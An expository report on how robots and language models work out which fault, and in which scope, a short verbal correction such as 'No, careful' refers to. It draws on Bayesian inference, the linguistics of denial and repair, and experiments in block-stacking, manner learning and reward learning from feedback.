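# How agents work out which behaviour a verbal correction refers to

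## What a verbal correction leaves unsaid

A verbal correction is a spoken or typed statement telling an agent, such as a robot or a language model, that something it did was wrong. It may or may not say what the agent should do instead. Research on how machines should respond comes from linguistics, robotics and the training of language models. All three fields face the same difficulty: a short complaint could refer to many different faults, so the agent has to infer which one the speaker meant before it can correct it.

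Suppose a household robot carries a full cup of coffee across a desk. It moves quickly, tilts the cup, and passes close to a laptop. Its owner says "No, careful," which could refer to any of these three faults. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) programmed a robot arm to let a cup tip in one task and to pass over a laptop in another, and asked participants to correct the arm by pushing it. Unlike the owner, who sees three faults at once and only speaks, the participants dealt with one fault at a time, and the researchers had shown them the motion they were supposed to produce.

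The robot now has to work out several things the correction didn't specify. The owner could be objecting to the arm's speed, the cup's tilt or its nearness to the laptop, since all three matter when the cup is full. The robot must also identify the moment the owner meant, because the wrist may have turned a second before the owner spoke, and the arm has moved again by the end of the sentence. "Careful" could mean that the robot should move the arm more slowly, hold the cup level, stay farther from the laptop or stop, and it doesn't specify how much slower or farther. The correction could apply only to this trip, to every full cup, or to anything that can spill. With "No", the owner may be rejecting the whole errand or only the way the robot is doing it.

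A longer correction helps, but it can still leave out the size of the change. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) watched robots fail and wrote a one-sentence correction for each task. A language model then turned each clause into four entries: a dimension of movement, a direction, a word for the size of the change, and a time window. "No, careful" fills in none of these. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes the vertical axis, downwards, "more", from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, but "more" doesn't specify an amount. After a few trials in simulation, the researchers set it to 0.5 to 0.8 of the largest step the robot's controller allows.

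### Terms

The *target* of a correction is the part or property of the behaviour that the speaker means to correct, such as the tilt of the cup. Its *scope* is the range of future situations where the speaker wants it to apply. *Attribution* is the agent's inference from a correction to its target and scope, and a *misattribution* gets either one wrong. If the owner objected to the tilt and the robot slows down, it has the wrong target. If the robot levels the cup but from then on carries sealed bottles just as cautiously, it has probably overgeneralized, which is an error of scope.

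*Collateral change* is a change to behaviour that the correction did not refer to. Misattribution usually causes it, but it can also happen when the attribution is correct. For example, the robot may correctly infer that the correction refers to the cup's tilt, then swing its elbow into a lamp while levelling the cup.

This report also uses some terms from machine learning. A *policy* is the rule or network an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, and a *trajectory* is the agent's sequence of states and actions. A *feature* is a measurable property of a state, action or trajectory, such as the speed of the arm, the angle of the cup or the distance to the laptop. A *reward function* scores behaviour and represents what the person wants. Robotics researchers often write it as a weighted sum of features, and a robot that gives tilt zero weight will tip the cup whenever tipping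 shortens the trip. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on new examples, which changes the network itself, so the effect lasts beyond the occasion.

Before a robot can apply a correction, it has to work out which behaviour the correction refers to. The correction can then change different parts of the system. Kwon and colleagues left the policy's network unchanged and added a short push to its actions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that edits the list of features instead. After the remark "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add distance to the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover other electronics, and drop a feature that no longer matters. The robot then learns new weights from demonstrations.

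### Attribution as Bayesian inference

One way to state the problem exactly is as Bayesian inference. The robot gives each candidate target a starting probability. For each candidate it then estimates how likely the owner would have been to say these words, at this moment, if that candidate were the real target:

P(target | words, timing, behaviour) ∝ P(words, timing | target, behaviour) × P(target | behaviour)

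The last factor is the prior, and the one before it is the likelihood. The prior depends on what the robot was doing. If its arm was barely moving, there is little reason to suspect that the correction was about speed. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot multiplies the two factors for each candidate and then scales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the owner says a little more, "Careful, it's full", and starts speaking just as the cup tips. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

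| Candidate target | Prior | Likelihood of the words | Probability after the words | Likelihood of the timing | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Tilt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Route | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

For the words, the products are 0.15 for speed, 0.15 for tilt and 0.04 for the route, and dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives the fourth column. A full cup is an equally good reason to go slowly or to hold it level, so the remark makes the route unlikely and leaves speed and tilt tied. Multiplying again to include the timing breaks the tie, giving 0.03 for speed, 0.12 for tilt and 0.008 for the route. Dividing by their sum, 0.158, puts tilt at 0.76, so a robot that acts on tilt would still be wrong about one time in four.

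The second multiplication assumes that words and timing are independent given the target and the behaviour. If we already know that the owner minds the tilt, for example, knowing when they spoke must not help predict which words they chose. Real speakers may well violate this assumption. This owner might say "Careful, it's full" only when they see the cup tipping, whatever their complaint is. In that case the timing adds nothing to the words, so the correct probabilities stay at 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, and the 0.76 comes from counting the same evidence twice.

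Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, made a similar assumption and checked it. They used recordings of 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it fitted blocks into holes and could grab the arm at any time. The model assumed that the timing of a grab was independent of its position and initial velocity, given the goal and the robot's planned path. In the horizontal plane, the correlations with timing were all below 0.1. For the height of the grab, the correlation was −0.60, which the researchers set aside because the goals differed only horizontally. That is reasonable for their task, but a weak correlation does not establish the independence that the formula needs.

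In the study, adding timing to the position and direction of the grab improved the estimate of the person's goal only when the latest corrections were left out. When they were included, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing did not help at all when the estimate also used the point where the person let go. Nobody in the study corrected the robot by speaking, so the 0.8 in the table is not based on a measurement.

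We can avoid the independence assumption by taking the pieces of evidence in order and letting the later one depend on the earlier. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for people who steer a simulated car and talk at the same time. Its formula multiplies the probability of the steering correction, given what the person wants, by the probability of the words, given both the steering and what the person wants. The language model that interprets the words is therefore also given the features that the steering changed. If a driver swerves away from a puddle and a traffic cone and says "Stay away!", the model can mark both as relevant and propose only a cautious update, whereas "Stay away from cones" supports a large update on one feature. The same ordering would work for the cup, but it would require estimating how the timing depends on the words.

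In practice, designers often skip the Bayesian calculation. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* gives a version of Bayes' rule for spoken corrections that treats all feature sets as equally probable at the start and has no term for timing. The system then has a language model propose the best feature set directly, so the formula describes what a good answer would be but not how the system reaches it. The paper acknowledges two limitations. The method treats a correction as evidence of which features matter, but not how much, so it loses the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop". It also relies on the language model's common sense, which handles widely shared preferences easily but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones.

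Another weakness is that the formula divides belief only among the three candidates on the list. If the owner was worried about a guest's sleeve, which is not on the list, the three probabilities will still add up to one, and the agent can't tell from them that the right answer is missing.

### How a correction differs from an instruction and from a reward

An instruction comes before an act and describes something to achieve, whereas a correction comes during or after the act and gets much of its meaning from what the agent has just done. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) built a robot arm that accepts both. The user asks it to put a book on a shelf, steers with a joystick, and can interrupt with "tilt down a little bit" or "no, towards the blue marker". These corrections name a direction or an object, so they specify what the robot should do instead. The system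 therefore treats "tilt down a little bit" as needing no information about the surrounding scene. "No, careful" is a harder case because it means very little without the cup, the tilt and the laptop.

People who teach also seem to treat correcting as a distinct activity. Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021), in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, asked ten participants to teach a simulated robot, played by a researcher, to build walls from blocks. Their list of the teachers' intentions separates correcting the student's knowledge and revising from informing, expanding on past knowledge and testing.

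At the other extreme, a numerical reward gives a verdict and no content. Much language model training relies on such verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This process discards the reasons for people's choices. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the usual signal at a single bit per attempt and point out that a sentence can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. Even when a judge writes such sentences, standard methods typically compress them into one number and can lose useful information, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). A score of 0.2 for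 the coffee trip would fit all three faults equally well. The robot would have to make many more trips, varying speed, tilt and route, to find out which fault had lowered the score.

Many real corrections give little more information than a number would. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports 101 pieces of feedback in 223 conversations between people and chatbots. In 31 of these, the user told the model it was wrong. Eighteen gave some information about the error or the fix, and 13 gave none ("That's incorrect"). In the largest group, 37 cases, users repeated or rephrased their request, so the model has to work out the fault by comparing the new wording with its own answer. Bare complaints are clearly not rare, although the counts are small and one person did most of the annotation.

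More content in a correction does not guarantee more learning. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, applied the same categories to every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. They also tested whether the content of a complaint improves a model more than the fact of the complaint alone. The content helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

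### When a correction only seems to have worked

After "No, careful", the robot makes its next trip slowly and spills nothing, so the owner concludes that the fault is gone. If the robot has attributed the complaint to its speed, it still tilts the cup and will spill a fuller one. Watching the same trip again cannot show whether the robot blamed its speed or the tilt, because the desk stays dry either way. The owner also stops complaining, so the robot gets no further evidence that could correct the mistake. Where developers use the correction for fine-tuning, the mistaken lesson becomes part of the policy and carries over to tasks that nobody is watching.

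Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) note in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a physical correction that drags an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. A learner can therefore fit the drag perfectly and still learn the wrong lesson. In one of their tests, a cup stood beside the laptop during training, and every model that learned from drags attached the penalty to the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than to the laptop. The researchers generated the drags themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how often real users would cause this error, but it does show why it is useful for a user to say "laptop".

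The FLEX experiments tested a series of corrections over five stages, and the researchers changed the objects on the table between stages. A robot that had looked corrected at one stage could go wrong at the next. Methods with a narrower range of edits got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they picked up irrelevant features. Since the stages were built to expose such faults, the results show that the faults can stay hidden, but not how common they are.

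In a simulated test by Kwon and colleagues, a robot policy put a mug in a microwave and closed the door in 41 of 50 attempts. When the researchers replayed one correction on all 50, 5 of the 9 failures became successes but 8 of the 41 successes became failures, a net loss of three successes. Chance may explain part of this result, because each run has fresh random noise. If failures struck at random, rerunning the 41 successes without the correction would turn about seven into failures, but the researchers did not run that comparison. In their main simulation tests, they replayed corrections only on attempts that had already failed, so they could count the failures a correction fixed but not the successes it would have spoiled.

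## How the dialogue narrows what is being denied

People who correct someone usually reject only part of what the other person said or did. If one speaker says "Mary ate the last sandwich" and another answers "No, it was Tom", the second speaker denies that Mary ate it but accepts that somebody did. *Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) starts from this exchange and applies the idea to physical actions. A person who tells a robot "no, the other cup" still wants a cup. If the robot can work out which parts of its behaviour the speaker accepts, it has far fewer candidates for what the correction refers to.

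### Removing only the part that is wrong

Linguists call this kind of speech act a *denial*. *Denials in discourse* (van der Sandt and Maier, 2003) defines it by its effect on the conversation, which is to remove something from the record of what the speakers have established, whereas an assertion adds to that record. A denial need not contain a negative word. "Herb is tolerant" is a denial if the previous speaker said that Herb is not tolerant, so an agent that listens only for "no" and "not" will miss some corrections.

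A speaker can also object to something that the other person never said outright. Someone who says "The king of France is bald" assumes that France has a king, and a listener may object to that assumption. Similarly, saying "It is possible that the pope is right" suggests that it isn't certain. A listener who replies "It's not possible, it's necessary" is rejecting that suggestion, not the statement itself. Taken literally, the reply would contradict itself, because anything necessary is also possible.

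In an earlier version of the theory, van der Sandt handled such replies by removing everything the previous utterance had contributed, which removes too much. After "A man jumped off the bridge", someone may reply "He didn't jump, he was pushed." If the listener deletes the whole first sentence, the man is deleted too, and "he" no longer refers to anyone.

Van der Sandt and Maier therefore label each piece of information as background or as something the speaker asserted, took for granted or only suggested. After a denial, their procedure waits for the correction, finds the smallest set of these kinds of information that contradicts it, and negates only that material. In the pope example, "it's necessary" contradicts the suggestion of uncertainty but not the statement that he may be right, so the statement is not negated. The labels are too coarse for the bridge example, because the man and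 the jump are both part of what the first speaker asserted. Van der Sandt and Maier note that such cases need a finer procedure that removes the smallest contradictory piece within a kind.

The theory is supported by constructed examples, but it helps explain why a bare "no" is so hard to use. The procedure finds the fault by looking for whatever clashes with the replacement, and a bare "no" supplies no replacement. "No, careful" is only slightly better, because it is hard to say which parts of a robot's movement contradict "careful".

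Stress can also narrow what is being denied. The *focus* of a sentence is the part that the speaker contrasts with the alternatives, and English speakers often mark it by stressing a word. The rest is background, which the speaker treats as agreed. Suppose an owner tells a robot, "The red cup goes on the shelf." If the owner stresses "shelf", they are probably objecting to where the robot put the red cup, but if they stress "red", the complaint is more likely that the robot put a different cup on the shelf. Van der Sandt and Maier suggest that focus could replace their labels in some cases. If a man says "That wasn't a LADY I kissed last night, it was my wife", the listener can keep the background, that he kissed someone, and drop only the stressed part. They left the details to a later paper.

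### Repairing a misunderstanding

Sometimes the agent does a task well but has misunderstood what the speaker asked for. Conversation analysts call the speaker's correction *third-position repair*. In the sequence Schegloff (1992) describes in *Repair after Next Turn*, a speaker says something, the hearer's response reveals a misunderstanding, and the first speaker then corrects it. Because nothing in the first turn seemed unclear, the hearer usually doesn't know anything is wrong until the repair comes.

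One of Schegloff's recordings comes from a civil defence headquarters. A press officer, Annie, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He says "Most of 'em" and starts pointing them out. Annie says she means the roads, not the shelters. He says "Oh!" and, after an eight-second pause, starts again with the roads. His first answer may have been accurate about the shelters. Annie keeps her question about what is open and closed and changes only what "ones" refers to.

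When a person instructs a robot, the robot's action takes the place of the hearer's response. Suppose a robot is told to bring a cup and brings a mug without spilling anything, and its owner says "no, I meant the glass one". The owner is correcting the robot's interpretation of "cup", since there was nothing wrong with the way it moved. A robot that responded by carrying the mug more slowly would have misattributed the correction. Annie's wording leaves less room for this error because she names both the wrong interpretation and the right one.

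Schegloff calls third position the last systematic opportunity to catch such a misunderstanding. In human conversation, people deal with most problems of understanding earlier, when the speaker rephrases mid-turn or the hearer checks before going on. If a robot acts without checking, its owner will have to correct more misunderstandings after it has acted.

### One sentence, two rules

Appelgren and Lascarides built a working program based on the idea of partial denial. Their simulated agent has to stack ten coloured blocks into one, two or three towers. It knows that every block must end up in a tower, but not that the towers must also obey rules about colour. It has no colour words or categories, and sees only a red, green and blue value for each block. Whenever the agent places a block that it will have to remove, a simulated teacher corrects it and states the rule.

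One of these corrections is "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks." It fits two rules:

- **Rule 1:** every red block is on a blue block, or ∀x (red(x) → ∃y (blue(y) ∧ on(x, y))).
- **Rule 2:** every blue block has a red block on it, or ∀y (blue(y) → ∃x (red(x) ∧ on(x, y))).

Rule 1 limits where red blocks can go but lets a yellow block sit on a blue one. Rule 2 limits what can go on blue blocks but lets a red block sit on a yellow one. A goal may contain either rule or both.

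Stress could separate the two rules. In "red blocks should be on BLUE blocks", the speaker is saying where red blocks belong, which is rule 1. Stressing "red" instead gives rule 2. The researchers left stress out to study how an agent could manage without it. They also noted that the speech recognisers of 2020 did not reliably recover focus from stress, and typed corrections have no stress. Even specialists can mix up the two patterns. An earlier paper, *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019), matched the stresses to the rules the other way round.

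The agent narrows the choice by assuming that the teacher's remark is coherent, which means that it connects sensibly to what has just happened. For this sentence, the condition is:

Corr(a, u) ↔ (r₁ ∈ G ∧ V(r₁, a)) ∨ (r₂ ∈ G ∧ V(r₂, a))

Here *a* is the agent's last action, *u* is the teacher's utterance, *G* is the goal, and V(r, a) means that the action violates rule r. The utterance corrects the action exactly when the action violates at least one rule that is in the goal and that the utterance could express. If the agent had put a yellow block on a green one with plenty of red and blue blocks still to place, a remark about red and blue would not explain the mistake. An agent that hears the remark can therefore conclude that the mistake involved something red or blue, even before it knows what those words mean. In the Bayesian formula in the first section, an incoherent interpretation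 has a likelihood of zero.

An action can violate a rule directly or indirectly. Suppose a blue block is at the top of the only tower, with one yellow and one red block left on the table, and the agent puts the yellow block on the blue one. This is a *direct violation* of rule 2, because the blue block now has a yellow block on it. It is an *indirect violation* of rule 1, because nothing in the tower breaks that rule yet, but the red block no longer has a blue block to go on, so the agent can't finish without undoing its move.

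The teacher uses the same words for direct and indirect violations, but points at different things. After a direct violation it points at the tower, and after an indirect one it points at a block that no longer has a place to go. The table shows this for the move just described and for another, in which the agent puts a red block on a yellow one and leaves a blue block on the table.

| The agent's move | Left on the table | The teacher points at | Violated rule |
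|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow onto blue | Red | The tower | Rule 2, directly |
| Yellow onto blue | Red | The red block | Rule 1, indirectly |
| Red onto yellow | Blue | The tower | Rule 1, directly |
| Red onto yellow | Blue | The blue block | Rule 2, indirectly |

Pointing at the tower indicates rule 2 after one move and rule 1 after the other, so the gesture alone isn't enough to identify the rule. The colours alone aren't enough either, because each move could violate either rule. An agent can identify the rule if it has both the gesture and the colours, and if it already knew the rule, it could work out the colours.

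At first the agent knows neither the rule nor which blocks are red or blue, so it has to estimate them together. Suppose the teacher points at the tower and, to use invented numbers, the agent gives the top block a 0.9 chance of being red, the block below it a 0.5 chance of being blue, and the two rules equal starting probabilities. For the correction to refer to rule 1, the top block must be red and the lower one not blue, which has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For it to refer to rule 2, the top block must not be red and the lower one must be blue, which has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives rule 1 a probability of 0.9. The correction also lowers the chance that the lower block is blue from 0.5 to 0.1.

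This last step applies only to corrections. An agent told "Put a red block on a blue block" can look for blocks that fit the words, but an agent told "No, that should be a blue block" should infer that the block in question is *not* blue. If it treated the correction as a description, it would store a wrong example of "blue" and make later corrections harder to interpret. The 2020 program uses such negative facts to choose between rules, but not to train its model of each colour. It adds a block to its examples of a colour only when the probability that the block has that colour is above 0.7.

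If neither rule has a probability above the same threshold of 0.7, the agent asks a yes-or-no question about one block, such as whether the block it has just placed is red. If the teacher has pointed at the tower, the agent can infer from "yes" that the teacher means rule 1 and the lower block isn't blue, and from "no" that the teacher means rule 2 and the lower block is blue. The agent needs to ask when both colour words are new to it, because the two rules are then equally probable.

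A third type of rule limits how many blocks of one colour a tower may contain, as in "No, you can only have one red block in any tower." This sentence has only one interpretation, but an agent can also learn from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose the goal includes this limit and rule 2, and the agent puts a blue block on a tower that already contains a red one. The blue block now needs a red block on it, which would exceed the limit. The agent hasn't broken either rule on its own, but it can no longer satisfy both, so the teacher states both. Stating only the limit would suggest that the agent had broken the limit alone. So if the teacher states only the limit, the agent can infer that the block it has just placed is red, and if the teacher states both rules, that it is blue.

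### How much the words helped

The researchers tested the agent in three settings, with 50 randomly generated goals in each. For every goal, a new agent worked through 50 building problems, and the researchers counted how many times the teacher corrected it. They compared it with two simpler agents, one that used the "no" and the pointing but ignored the rest of the sentence, and another that learned nothing from one problem to the next.

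| Rules in the goal | Learns nothing between problems | Uses "no" and pointing | Uses the whole correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on a colour, plus one rule of type 1 or 2 | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two rules of type 1 or 2 | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three rules of type 1 or 2 | 288 | 126 | 38 |

With three rules, the agent that used the whole correction made about three mistakes for every four problems, while the agent that used only "no" and pointing made about ten for every four. The gap between them grew from 60 mistakes in the easier setting to 88 in this harder one, but the ratio fell from about five to one to a little over three to one.

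The middle column is a demanding comparison because that agent had more information than a bare "no". When the teacher pointed at the tower, the agent learned not to put blocks of roughly the first colour on blocks of roughly the second. When the teacher pointed at a leftover block, it worked out two possible rules and then tried to break one of them to see whether the teacher would object. However, the count covers only mistakes and leaves out the language-using agent's questions, which a human teacher would have to spend time answering.

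The 2019 experiments suggest why the words helped so much. After training on a goal with a single rule, the agent that used language had learned exactly that rule. The agent without language had learned 25 rules about colour groups with labels such as "C15". Each rule came from particular blocks, and the agent had no way to tell that two shades were both "red". Appelgren and Lascarides also found that the language-using agent learned faster when all three rules mentioned red than when they shared no colours. It could reuse what it had learned about "red" from one rule when it interpreted the next.

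### Silence and "the same reason"

The teacher in these experiments always objects to a mistake, so the agent can also learn from the teacher's silence. Suppose the agent is fairly sure that every blue block needs a red one on top, and it puts a block of unknown colour on a blue one. If the teacher doesn't object, the new block is probably red. Silence also makes any rule that the move would have broken less likely.

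The teacher can also refer back to an earlier correction. If the agent makes two mistakes and hears "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks" each time, the first correction could be about rule 1 and the second about rule 2. If the second correction is "No, that is wrong for the same reason", both mistakes must have broken the same rule. What the agent knows about the blocks in one mistake then helps it interpret the other.

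Such a remark can change how the agent interprets an older correction. Suppose the teacher has said "No, put red blocks on blue blocks", and later "No, put purple blocks on pink blocks". After a third mistake, the teacher says "No, that is not red either." The word "either" implies an earlier block that wasn't red, and there isn't one in the correction about purple and pink blocks, so the agent connects "either" to the first correction. A block that wasn't red could have directly caused that first mistake only if the teacher meant rule 2, so the agent now knows which rule the first correction referred to.

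Using both silence and references back reduced the average number of mistakes from 23.6 to 15.4 with two rules, from 38.3 to 26.7 with three, and from 17.7 to 10.4 when the goal contained both rule 1 and rule 2 for the same pair of colours. In the last case, the agent tends to assume that only one of the two rules is in force, because it initially gives each rule a low probability, and references back help it to overcome that assumption. Statistical tests showed a clear benefit from silence, but showed one from references back only when the goal contained both rules. *Coherence, Symbol Grounding and Interactive Task Learning* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which silence helped significantly in all four comparisons and references back in three.

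These gains depend on a teacher who corrects every mistake at once, says only true things, and follows a strategy that the agent knows in advance. A person may stay silent because they looked away or needed a moment to react, and the agent would then treat the mistake as approved. The agent also knows that every correction is about one of three types of rule, and the researchers wrote by hand the list that links sentences to rules. If a teacher had some other rule in mind, the agent would still choose from that list. The three-candidate coffee example has the same weakness.

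Even in this small world, drawing every conclusion that a correction supports takes too much computation. Exact inference has to consider every combination of possible colours, and with eight blocks left on the table, each of which may or may not be red and may or may not be blue, there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. The agent therefore considers only the block on the table that the teacher points at. When the researchers tried to have it reason about all the remaining blocks after a correction that combined two rules, it had to evaluate about 2²⁰ combinations and kept running out of memory.

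When a person tells the agent that a tower has too many red blocks, the agent can learn from the top block alone or try to work out which other blocks in the tower are red. In the hardest version of this test, with two limits that each allowed three blocks of a colour, the second method reduced the average number of mistakes from 11.7 to 7.7. A designer has to weigh this improvement against the time the person waits for the agent to finish its calculation.

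### Corrections that borrow the rest of the instruction

Many corrections are too short to make sense without the preceding instruction. Röder and Eppe (2022), in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, describe a table with a green cube, a green cuboid and a red cube. A person tells a robot to "grasp the cube", and it goes for the red one. "Actually, the green" should send it to the green cube. The word "green" also fits the cuboid, so the robot has to carry over "grasp" and "cube" from the original instruction. The correction adds a missing detail to that instruction without replacing any of it.

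The program appends the correction to the instruction, and a neural network processes the combined text while the policy also takes in the current state of the table. The program doesn't mark which words of the instruction still apply after the correction. The agent learns this by trial and error in a simulation, where it gets a reward of −1 at every step until it meets the task's condition and 0 afterwards. A simulated instructor uses the same condition to detect when the robot touches the wrong object, and then gives the correction.

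Half of the training episodes included a correction. The researchers put two or three objects on the table and reported results for reaching and pushing, averaged over three training runs. They left out the tasks that were too hard for their agent. The agent learned to respond to corrections, but those with a negation, such as "not the red", were slightly harder for it than those that named the right object.

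With only two objects, however, this is weak evidence that the agent understands the correction. As Röder and Eppe point out, the agent basically has to switch to the other object whenever a correction appears, and it could do that without reading the words. Three objects make a better test, because the agent has to choose between the two it hasn't touched. In the pushing task with three objects, it needed millions of simulated steps before its success rate rose above the level it could reach by following uncorrected instructions alone.

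The researchers designed their method for misunderstandings that arise because the instruction is ambiguous, because the robot does not know a word or recognise an object, or because the person misspoke, for example by saying "red" instead of "green". In each case, the agent gets the same kind of extended instruction and goes to the new object. This is enough to finish the task, but a robot that also learns from corrections would need to tell the three causes apart. If it mistook a red apple for a tomato, it should change how it recognises tomatoes. If its owner misspoke, the robot understood "red" correctly, and changing what it associates with that word would misattribute the error.

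### Corrections of manner

"No, gently" leaves out even more. The speaker accepts the choice of action and object, and is correcting only how the agent performed the action. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2023) uses the example of wiping a table. Marker pen needs quick, firm strokes, but almonds need slow, gentle ones or they will fly everywhere.

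Even a complete correction such as "No, wipe almonds gently and slowly" can refer to several errors. Appelgren and Lascarides list three in an extended abstract of the work: the agent may not have recognised the almonds, may not have known that almonds need gentle and slow wiping, or may have thought that its wiping *was* gentle and slow. More than one of these can be true. Correcting them requires changes to, respectively, how the agent recognises objects, its rules, and its understanding of the words "gently" and "slowly".

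The shorter "No, gently" also leaves out which feature of the situation called for gentleness. In the experiment, the researchers replaced the wiping with an abstract task. The agent sees a coloured shape and chooses a speed, an energy and a direction, which the program draws as a curve. The teacher then says "yes" or gives a correction. If the agent sees a red square and hears "No, do it quickly", the teacher's rule may be to act quickly for red squares, for anything red, or for any square.

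The agent keeps all three rules, and its belief in each is α/(α + β), where α counts the evidence for the rule and β the evidence against it. Suppose that both start at 1 (a value chosen here for illustration) and that the agent is certain of the colour. The correction adds 1 to α for every rule, which raises each belief from 1/2 to 2/3. Later the agent acts slowly on a red heart and the teacher says "yes". This adds 1 to β for the rule about anything red, so belief in that rule falls back to 1/2, while the other two stay at 2/3. When the agent isn't sure of a colour, it adds the probability of that colour instead of a full 1.

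The agent must also learn what "gently" means as an amount of energy. "No, gently" shows that the energy it just used was not gentle, so each correction rules out part of the scale. A "yes" can give a positive example, but only if the agent is already fairly confident that a rule required gentleness in that situation. The agent combines both kinds of example to estimate which part of the scale counts as gentle.

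The researchers compared five agents in two experiments, each with five sets of rules and 100 situations per set. The teacher always named the colour or shape that mattered in one experiment, but left it out for half of the rules in the other. The table gives the average number of mistakes.

| Agent | Every correction complete | Half of the rules corrected incompletely |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
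| Uses the words but no negative examples of manner | 10 | 22 |
| Uses only "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Learns nothing from "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Uses everything | 5 | 11 |

The agent that used everything did best in both experiments. It made more than twice as many mistakes when some corrections were incomplete, but we can't attribute the whole increase to the missing words. The random agent, which ignores corrections, also made nearly twice as many mistakes, so the second set of tasks was probably harder. The best agent made 31% as many mistakes as the random agent with complete corrections and 35% as many with incomplete ones. We can't conclude much from such a small difference, because each experiment had only five sets of rules and results varied widely between them.

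An agent can also do badly when it understands the words of a correction but doesn't use the fact that they describe what it failed to do. With incomplete corrections, the agent that ignored negative examples made 22 mistakes, more than the 16 made by the agent that used only "yes" and "no". The researchers were unsure why, but suggest that it may have had too few positive examples it was confident enough to use, on top of its uncertainty about the rules.

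The agent also had two kinds of help that a household robot might lack. For every rule that the teacher left incomplete, another correction mentioned the relevant colour in full, because otherwise the agent would never have learned that the colour category existed. The researchers also told the agent in advance which dimension each adverb described, so it knew that "gently" referred to energy and only had to learn how much. "Careful" in the coffee example isn't tied to one dimension, so the robot would first have to work out which one its owner meant.

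## Inferring which property of the behaviour mattered

Most of the systems in this section treat a correction as evidence about the unknown feature weights in the person's reward function. If an agent changes the weight of the wrong feature, the error affects every plan it makes with those weights.

### Turning a remark into evidence

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to study how ordinary remarks can serve as this evidence. A learner has eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured objects, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour determines whether its value is positive or negative, and its shape determines how large that value is. The learner cannot see the values, but a teacher can, and the teacher then types any message they like.

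The researchers' program reduces each message to a sentiment, ζ, which is a number for how positive or negative the words are, and a target vector, f, which lists the features the message is about. The program fills in f differently for three kinds of feedback.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Target vector |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative: judges what the learner did | "Keep it up excellent" | f = n(τ), the feature counts of the whole trajectory τ |
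| Imperative: points to another action | "Top left would have been better" | f = n(G(u)), the feature counts of the actions G(u) that the utterance u refers to |
| Descriptive: names a feature | "I think Yellow is bad" | f = I(u), which is 1 for each feature named in u and 0 for the rest |

The program then assumes that the sentiment depends on the teacher's weights, w, plus some random noise:

ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²)

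Here f·w is the sum of each entry of f multiplied by its matching weight. The program starts by estimating every weight at 0 with a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. The noise variance, σ², is 0.5. After each message, the program adjusts its estimates of the weights to bring f·w closer to the sentiment. It also scales f so that the entries add up to 1, which stops a remark about many objects from counting more than a remark about one.

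Suppose the learner collects three objects of a kind that the teacher likes and one of a kind that the teacher dislikes, and the teacher types "good job". The message is evaluative, so f = (0.75, 0.25). If its sentiment is 17, the new weights are:

w = 25 × f × 17 / (25 × (0.75² + 0.25²) + 0.5) = 25 × f × 17 / 16.125

This gives weights of about +19.8 for the liked kind and +6.6 for the disliked kind. The teacher was praising the round as a whole, but the program has credited everything in it, in proportion to how often it appeared. Because the score is a sum, the program treats any object with a positive weight as worth collecting. Before each round, it draws a set of weights at random from its current belief. The weight for the disliked kind still has a standard deviation of about 4.8, so it will be positive in about 92% of draws.

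One descriptive remark can undo this. If the teacher criticises the disliked kind by name, with a sentiment of −16, the weights become about +26.9 for the liked kind and −15.5 for the disliked kind. The liked kind's weight rises, although the teacher didn't mention that kind, because it alone now explains the earlier praise.

### How well people could teach the programs

Sumers and colleagues first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. Teachers tended to describe features early and switch to praise as their learners improved. This order reduces the risk of misattribution because the learner is collecting fewer bad objects by the time the teacher says "good job".

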